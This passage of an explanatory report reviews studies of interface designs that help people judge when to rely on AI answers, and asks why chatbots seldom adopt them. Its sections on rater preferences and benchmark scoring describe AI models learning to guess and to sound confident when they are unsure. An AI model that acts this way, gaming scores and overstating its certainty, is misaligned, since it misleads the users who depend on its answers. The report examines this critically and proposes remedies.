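People found all three designs less helpful than plain advice, and they rated highlighting lower on accuracy too. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly relied on the AI or wrongly ignored it than when they had correctly chosen whether to rely on it.

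Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, which is one of the designs Buçinca and colleagues tested. The group with plain advice had therefore already done some thinking, but they still followed unhelpful advice in more than half of the logic cases where it differed from their first answer.

### When the advice appears

Designers can also change when people see the advice. *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs, closer to the accuracy of many real tools than the 50% or 75% in other experiments.

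In the first experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's verdict beside every pair or could press a key to see it. With the key, they asked for the verdict in only 27% of cases. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse with the key than with the verdict always on screen, apparently because they often didn't ask for help they needed. When they asked, they tended to follow the advice, right or wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

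In the second experiment, people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a score of how similar the two faces were. They asked in about 13% of cases, and were then less likely to agree with the AI. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for advice when they can't decide, and for supporting details when they already doubt the advice. Asking for the score did not help. When the verdict was right, people who asked for the score made more mistakes than people who did not.

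In the third experiment, 86 people decided on their own first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them. The published percentages imply that they switched to the AI's verdict in about 59% of the disagreements where it was right and 16% of those where it was wrong, which is fairly good discernment (a d′ of about 1.2). They got 93.2% of pairs right, slightly better than the AI alone but not significantly better than the roughly 92.3% they got when the verdict was on screen from the start.

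This design doesn't help when a person and the AI make the same mistake, because it then shows nothing. In only 0.9% of all cases, people saw a wrong verdict and accepted it, down from 2.1% when the verdict was always on screen. But in another 1.9% of cases, they had already made the AI's mistake themselves, so no disagreement prompted them to look again. Altogether, they agreed with a wrong verdict slightly more often than when it was always on screen.

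### Sources and visible contradictions

Some designs make answers easier to check and leave people to decide for themselves whether to accept them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the most common of these, links to sources, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of the questions wrongly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

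| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Minutes spent when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 1.44 |

The negative values of d′ come from the choice of questions, which most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Explanations made people accept more right and wrong answers. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and spend longer on the wrong ones. Sources therefore improved people's judgment, but from a very low starting point. Even with sources and no explanation, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

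Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one on every question that had them. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 19.5% of the time if its answer had no sources, 24.2% if it had sources they didn't open, and 37.0% if they opened at least one. People chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were all real and mostly accurate, yet people who opened one still missed most of the questions the AI got wrong.

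Explanations may also discourage checking. People opened links slightly less often when the answer included an explanation (p = 0.086). Similarly, the scored reasoning steps in the medical experiment reduced clicks. Kim and colleagues suggest putting the sources above the explanation.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent but wrong explanation. Some of this difference may come from the questions themselves, because the contradictions arose by accident and only on particular questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a tool that pointed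 contradictions out would give readers a good reason for doubt, though it would have missed three quarters of the wrong answers.

### Several answers at once

An interface can make disagreement visible by showing more than one answer to the same question. In *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), 252 people read one, two or three AI passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. Participants then answered three questions about the content.

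People who saw passages that disagreed thought the AI was less capable. They also seemed to understand the material better, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their average scores were similar to those of people who saw consistent passages, and a benefit appeared only after Lee and colleagues adjusted for factors such as how many of the passages were right and which came first. In that analysis, two conflicting passages helped, but three did not.

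In the study, 54 of the 57 people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer when every passage agreed. When one of three passages disagreed, a smaller share switched to the majority answer. They switched at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong: 27 of the 38 people who had started out wrong (71%) switched to a correct majority answer, and 11 of the 16 who had started out right (69%) switched to a wrong one. Disagreement therefore made people less willing to follow the AI but did not help them see when it was right. Some said they had counted the passages, while others chose the one that seemed more logical or fluent.

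The experiment used one question and only 18 people for each arrangement of passages. A product would also let through errors that the model repeats in every passage, because nearly everyone was persuaded when the passages agreed.

### From a mark to a next step

Highlighting shows readers where to look but usually not what might be wrong or how to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tries to supply both. It marks doubtful words, sentences and connections between statements, and lists them in order of priority. Selecting one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and recommends an action, such as searching the web, asking another model or leaving the point unresolved. The tool calculates doubt scores for individual claims from signals produced while the text was being written, adjusted using about 7,000 labelled examples.

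Eighteen people tested U-Lens by preparing an AI-written text for a teammate, with only enough time to check five points. Each person did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler version that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both versions used the same scoring method, so the comparison mostly tests how to present doubt.

| Average result | Support labels | U-Lens |
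|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Time per check (minutes) | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Checks spent on text with no error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% (difference not significant) |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

People worked faster with U-Lens, wasted fewer checks and found the task less demanding. They may also have judged the checked claims better, but the 10-point difference could be chance in a group this small. They took the tool's main recommendation in 43 of 90 checks, so they did not follow it blindly. Some found the recommendation most useful for working out what to ask or search for.

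The evaluation favoured U-Lens because every text contained several errors. Mei and colleagues had excluded nearly flawless texts, where even the top of the list would be mostly false alarms. They also measured how well people used their five checks, not how many errors remained in the finished text. Several participants worried about those remaining errors, and one said that if a mistake appeared in a sentence U-Lens had not marked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

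### Asking instead of answering

An AI can also withhold its answer and ask questions that lead people to their own. Part of the case for this is what happens to people's skills when they don't have to think. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged news headlines and pictures as real or fake over a month. In each session, they gave a verdict, discussed it with a chatbot for up to nine exchanges and then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong in testing.

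People were 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help. Their unassisted accuracy on the new items that followed was about 15 percentage points lower in the fourth week than at the start. About a quarter felt they were improving, according to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*.

The decline is weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the drop could reflect boredom or tiredness. Each person judged only four new items alone per session, which makes individual scores very coarse. Accuracy also did not change significantly over the month on the items people judged before talking to the chatbot.

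The evidence for having a chatbot ask questions is weaker still. Rani and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to persuade people, not to question them. When they later analysed the conversations, they found that guided questions went with better unassisted judgment afterwards, although the questions slowed people down at the time. Valdemar Danry, a lead author, told MIT News that AIs that "ask" are better at helping people learn than those that "tell". But people who are already good at the task may draw more questions from a chatbot, which could explain the link. To find out, the researchers would need to assign some people to a chatbot that asks and others to one that answers. The nearest randomised test of withholding an answer is the implicit answer in the jar experiment, where many people went without the advice.

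### When a check is worth its cost

Every one of these designs costs time, and the check may not find the error. A simple sum shows when checking pays:

p × c × L > k,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, c the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss from accepting it and k the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes three minutes and finds 70% of errors, figures close to those in the U-Lens experiment. If one answer in five is wrong, checking pays when a mistake would cost more than 3 / (0.2 × 0.7), or about 21 minutes of work to put right.

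| Share of answers that are wrong | Checking pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9 minutes |
| 20% | 21 minutes |
| 5% | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| 1% | 7 hours |

When little is at stake, people who skip checks are therefore often being sensible, even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

Marks help people decide which claims to check because they change p, the chance that a claim is wrong. In the earlier detector example, where 5% of claims were wrong, 27% of the marked claims and about 1.7% of the unmarked ones were errors. Checking a marked claim saves time on average if missing a mistake would waste more than 16 minutes. For an unmarked claim, the threshold is about four hours. A tool such as U-Lens also lowers k, the time a check takes, by telling people what to look for.

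Checking can also make people's judgments less accurate. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

It also describes what people ought to do, but Yazan and colleagues found that in practice the decision to check depends more on the person than on the answer. In Kim's study, 189 people never clicked a link and 45 always did, which fits that pattern. Making checks easier probably gives the most help to people who already check. Forcing people to check reaches everyone else, but it requires effort for every answer, including the correct ones.

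A 30-second wait on each of 100 answers takes 50 minutes. If five of the answers are wrong and the wait cuts the share of wrong answers that people accept from 64% to 48%, as the forcing designs did with the meals, it prevents an average of 0.8 mistakes. That is about an hour of waiting for each mistake prevented, not counting any right answers that people reject. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using the strongest forms of forcing only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Finding those cases requires a detector, which would still miss some errors.

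## Why have few AI products adopted these designs?

The main chatbots in late 2026 use few of these designs. They usually show a general warning, which has the weakest experimental results, and links to sources, which most people never open. The usual explanations are commercial, and some are more convincing than others.

### What chatbots show now

Google's chatbot, Gemini, is an example. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini may give inaccurate information and tells people not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice. Some answers have a Sources button that opens a panel of links. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* explains that these links may lead to content "related to parts of" the answer, so a linked page may not support what the answer says. Google's help pages don't describe any display of how confident Gemini is in its answers.

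ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes. Answers that draw on a web search also have citations in the text and a Sources button, according to The Day After AI's *How Google's Gemini Double-Check Tool Fights AI Hallucinations*. Neither the warning nor the citations show readers which statements are most likely to be wrong.

Google has also put general warnings on AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) reports that a small line advising readers to check important information appeared in April 2025, and that Google was testing a much larger notice by November. According to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*, Google is adding labels for readers' preferred sources and for "Highly Cited" reporting. These labels describe the source article, and the summary can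 still misreport it.

### Google's double-check button

For more than two and a half years, Google did offer something close to highlighting. Google's *Release Notes* date the feature to September 2023, when it arrived in Bard, as Gemini was then called. Users pressed a button under an answer, and the system searched the web for content that matched or differed from each statement. Google extended the feature to most of Bard's languages in February 2024. By May of that year, Google was explaining the colours as follows:

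| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Google Search found content that is probably similar to the statement |
| Orange | Google Search found content that is probably different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to judge the statement, or it was not a factual claim |

Like other checks against sources, this feature could catch errors that a model repeats, but its colours were hard to interpret. Orange marked both statements that the search contradicted and statements for which it found nothing, which call for different responses. Unmarked text could be an opinion or a fact that the system could not check. The feature also skipped code and some tables, even though many answers put their figures in tables.

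Green did not mean that a statement was true, either. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* warned that a page the feature presented as similar might contradict Gemini or be wrong. Some people took the colours to mean more than Google had promised. Thoughts Brewing's video tutorial *Gemini's Double-Check Response* (2026) told viewers that green meant an exact match and orange meant that a page disagreed with the statement.

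In *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, Microsoft presents Google's feature as a good example of showing uncertainty and says that it makes checking easier. Microsoft also calls the checking "proactive", but it ran only when the user asked for it, so people who never doubted an answer had no reason to press the button. Google advertised the feature as "Built-in fact checking", but its announcements give no figures for how many people used it or whether it helped them catch errors.

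The button became harder to find before it disappeared. In early 2025 it was directly under each answer. By December 2025, according to The Day After AI, users had to open a menu to reach it, and it was still there on 19 May 2026, when Thoughts Brewing published its tutorial. On 25 May, Google's help index still listed a page called "View related sources and double-check responses". By 24 November, Google had shortened the title to "View related sources". The page used to explain the colours but now describes only links, although it is still under a heading that begins "Double-check".

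Google therefore dropped the feature from its documentation at some point in those six months, and presumably from the product too. It didn't announce a removal in its release notes up to the end of July 2026. The reason could be low use, high costs, mistaken colours or a preference for source links. Google added source links to the ends of paragraphs in July 2024 and extended them to paying business customers that September. In April 2025 it replaced a scrolling list with the Sources button, as Android Authority's *Gemini could clean up how it shares sources, similar to ChatGPT* (2025) reported. Links may have replaced the colours, but this sequence doesn't establish that they did.

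### Have medical disclaimers disappeared?

Even general warnings seem to have become rarer in medical answers, where mistakes are serious. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions and 1,500 medical images, submitting each three times. It measured how often the answers included an explicit disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. For the questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

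The press reported this as the near-disappearance of medical warnings. Disclaimers did decline by the study's definition, but that definition is narrow. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. They also accessed the models through the interface that software developers use, so they would have missed any fixed notice on a chatbot's screen. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and more than three quarters of its disclaimers were in answers about mental health or managing symptoms.

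The paper's figures for images appear to contain a mistake. It reports that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but also that one of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included them with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Averaging the paper's figures for the four models gives about 10%, so disclaimers on images had become less common by 2025 but had not vanished.

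Advice to see a doctor is still very common. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four models 227 real questions from patients and found that 97% of the 908 answers suggested consulting a professional. xAI's Grok 3, which was tested in both studies, gave no disclaimers in the first but clearly or urgently recommended seeing a professional in 89% of its answers in the second. Part of the contrast comes from the questions. Reis and colleagues kept only those in which patients described undiagnosed symptoms and wanted advice, and a referral is a natural response to such questions.

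Newer chatbots include health disclaimers more often in some tasks than in others. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain, but in only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every text answer but in none of the answers about images.

Chatbots, then, have mostly stopped saying that they are not doctors. This probably matters less than the press coverage implied, because the statement was only another general warning. A referral at least gives the reader something to do. In the study by Reis and colleagues, all four models also gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases, so the referrals gave some indication of how serious the symptoms were, though not of whether the answer was right.

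It is unknown why the disclaimers disappeared. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read images more accurately included fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. But newer models tend to be more accurate and to include fewer disclaimers, so the correlation could simply reflect changes over time. The researchers note that developers do not publish the design changes that would show why.

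### Would users leave a hesitant assistant?

One commercial argument is that people want answers and would abandon an assistant that often expressed uncertainty. Wei Xing predicted this in a 2025 essay about OpenAI's research on hallucination. The prediction is plausible, but it is not a measurement of user behavior.

The argument is strongest against refusing to answer. Someone who asks for a date and reads "I don't know" gains nothing and may try a rival product. Highlighting leaves the answer in place, so the user loses less. The earlier experiments loosely fit this distinction. Highlighting and forcing designs reduced satisfaction little or not at all in the car, IBM and meal experiments, while first-person hedges made people less willing to use a medical search assistant.

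The best evidence for the companies' worry is Li and Aral's large study, in which highlighting lowered both trust and clicks. Both declines would matter to a company that earns money from attention.

Even so, none of these experiments tracked people choosing between competing assistants over weeks or months, so they can't show whether anyone would leave. A company can measure this by marking doubtful statements for a random group of users and comparing how many of them come back with how many other users do. If the large developers have run such tests, they have not made the results widely known. Such a test would also show only what happens when one company acts alone. If every major chatbot marked its doubtful statements, users could not avoid the marks by switching from one to another.

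### Computing and speed

A second argument, that estimating uncertainty costs too much, holds for only some detectors. Sampling many answers to every question would be a serious expense for a free service with hundreds of millions of users. A probe such as SpanUQ adds very little cost, and a company that runs its own model has the access a probe needs. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain the absence of marks.

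Companies already use extra computing to improve answers. In August 2025, Google launched Deep Think, a mode that generates several lines of reasoning in parallel, for subscribers to its most expensive plan. Such a system could compare the conclusions and report how far they agree, using little computing beyond the comparison itself. The comparison would still miss errors that all the lines of reasoning share.

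Speed may be the greater constraint. In January 2026 Google added an "Answer now" button that stops Gemini's reasoning and gets a reply from a faster model (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). Some users are evidently unwilling to wait for a better answer, and would dislike a check that delayed every reply. But the system can show the answer at once and colour it a few seconds later, when the check is done, or check only the names, dates and figures. Google's double-check button avoided the delay and most of the expense by running only on request, but users who didn't ask for a check didn't get one.

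### What voters and raters reward

Developers also train chatbots on people's preferences. In the usual method, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater who doesn't know the right answer has little besides style to judge by. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and the chatbot learns to sound confident.

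Preference training encourages models to sound confident, but it also has benefits. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which such training reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Developers can counter the pressure towards confidence by instructing raters to penalise unsupported certainty.

Public leaderboards add a similar pressure. On LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site turns millions of votes into a rating for each model, using a formula in which only the difference between two ratings matters:

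log-odds that A beats B = a − b,

where a and b are the strengths of the two models. If voters like long answers with headings and lists, a model that writes them will gain strength even if its answers contain nothing better.

Style control is LMArena's adjustment for this. It adds terms to the formula for the difference in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages:

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + (effect of style) × (difference in style).

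The site estimates the models' strengths and the effects of style together, from the same votes. Suppose a model A beats a model B in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If A's answers are longer and more heavily formatted, and the site estimates from all the votes that this difference adds 0.30, A's own advantage is only 0.11. Voters would then prefer A in about 53% of comparisons in which the two answers had the same style. On the 400-point scale used for chess ratings, A's lead would shrink from about 70 points to 18.

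Style control adjusts for the most visible parts of polish, but it doesn't account for a confident tone or for accuracy, so a fluent error can still win votes. It can also remove credit that a model deserves, because an answer may be longer because it contains more useful information. And it corrects the ranking without changing what people like, so a company whose users enjoy headings has the same reason as before to supply them.

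Google's release notes suggest that it sees formatting as a selling point. In March 2025 it announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached first place on LMArena. That September it promoted "improved formatting", with more headers, lists and tables, and in May 2026 it introduced a design meant to replace plain text with images, timelines and narrated video. None of this is deceptive, and a table can make an answer easier to check. But Google did not announce the end of the coloured checks.

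### What benchmarks reward

Developers compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as well as on votes. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models learn to guess because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model can expect its highest score if it never abstains.

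"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The nine include GPQA, a test of graduate-level science; SWE-bench, a set of software repairs; and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is to take points away for mistakes and to state the rule in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

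p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 at this point, but a 2-point penalty would put the threshold at 67%.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 is a gain of 0.2 points. One that is 70% sure should not, since 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 is a loss of 0.2.

A hypothetical example shows how much the rule can change a ranking. Two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 70 correctly without guessing and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One always guesses, and on average gets 9 of the remaining 30 right and 21 wrong. The other responds "I don't know" to all 30.

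| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 70 |
| 1 | 50% | 58 | 70 |
| 3 | 75% | 16 | 70 |
| 9 | 90% | −110 | 70 |

On an ordinary leaderboard, a model that guesses beats its rival by nine points, though it makes 21 errors and the rival makes none. Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers to discourage guessing, including India's entrance tests for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT.

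Kalai and colleagues want to add a penalty for wrong answers to the well-known benchmarks rather than create new ones for hallucination. A developer has little reason to do well on a specialist test if the same behaviour loses it points on the famous ones. They quote the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that hallucination benchmarks had failed to "gain traction". They also point out that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

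Benchmark scoring only partly explains why these interface designs are missing. It helps to explain why models seldom express uncertainty, but it doesn't stop a product team from computing an uncertainty score and colouring the text, since benchmarks don't evaluate the interface. The remedy also depends on the model being able to estimate fairly well how likely it is to be right. A model that gives a wrong date with 97% confidence would still answer under any of the penalties in the table. OpenAI and its competitors could reward honest abstention in their own training without waiting for the leaderboards to change, if they were willing to accept lower scores on them.

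### Reasons to hold back

A careful company might also have reasons other than sales to wait. Experiments on these designs have had mixed results, and marks would raise false alarms in a product that is usually right. Microsoft praises Google's button but warns that measures against overreliance "can backfire" and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

Ease of deployment also matters, and the designs that companies find easiest to adopt are not the ones with the best results. Blanchard and colleagues observe that highlighting individual words is harder to put into a working product than a general warning. They also doubt that an organisation would choose to have its own assistant announce that it has no data on a question.

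A company may also prefer to spend its money on improving the answers, by connecting the model to a checked set of documents or having an employee review some replies before they go out. Unlike marks or warnings, these measures work even when the reader isn't paying attention. But fewer model errors don't automatically lead to better decisions by users. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which leading models identified patients' conditions well on their own, but members of the public using those models did no better than people using their usual sources. Some of the models' accuracy was lost between the answer and the reader, where only the interface can help.

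Businesses may be better customers for these designs than the public is. A firm bears the losses from its employees' mistakes, and it can often supply the documents against which a system should check an answer. Such documents made accurate marks possible for the climate storytellers. Accenture was interested enough to test highlighting on its own staff, but that doesn't show that firms would pay for it, and consumer chatbots set most people's expectations of what an AI answer looks like.

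### Courts and regulators

Liability could change what companies gain from a warning. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot misled a customer, even though correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from such cases that disclosing the possibility of error gives an organisation only limited protection. Courts in several countries have also penalised lawyers who filed documents containing invented citations, treating the problem as the lawyers' failure to check.

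These rulings hold whoever uses the AI's words responsible for its errors. An airline therefore has good reason to make sure its chatbot states the refund rules correctly, perhaps by checking each reply against the written policy before sending it. It has much less reason to show customers a refund rule shaded orange to signal doubt. If the system is unsure, passing the customer to an employee is the better response. Saved doubt scores might even count against a company that let a doubtful statement stand.

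Regulation is a weaker source of pressure. Sharma and colleagues recommend that disclaimers be compulsory in medical answers and adapt to how serious the case is, but this is only a proposal. The main transparency rule in the European Union's AI Act, Article 50, requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system and that AI-generated content be identifiable. Neither duty concerns whether the content is true, so a chatbot can meet both with a fixed label that doesn't show readers which statements are in doubt.
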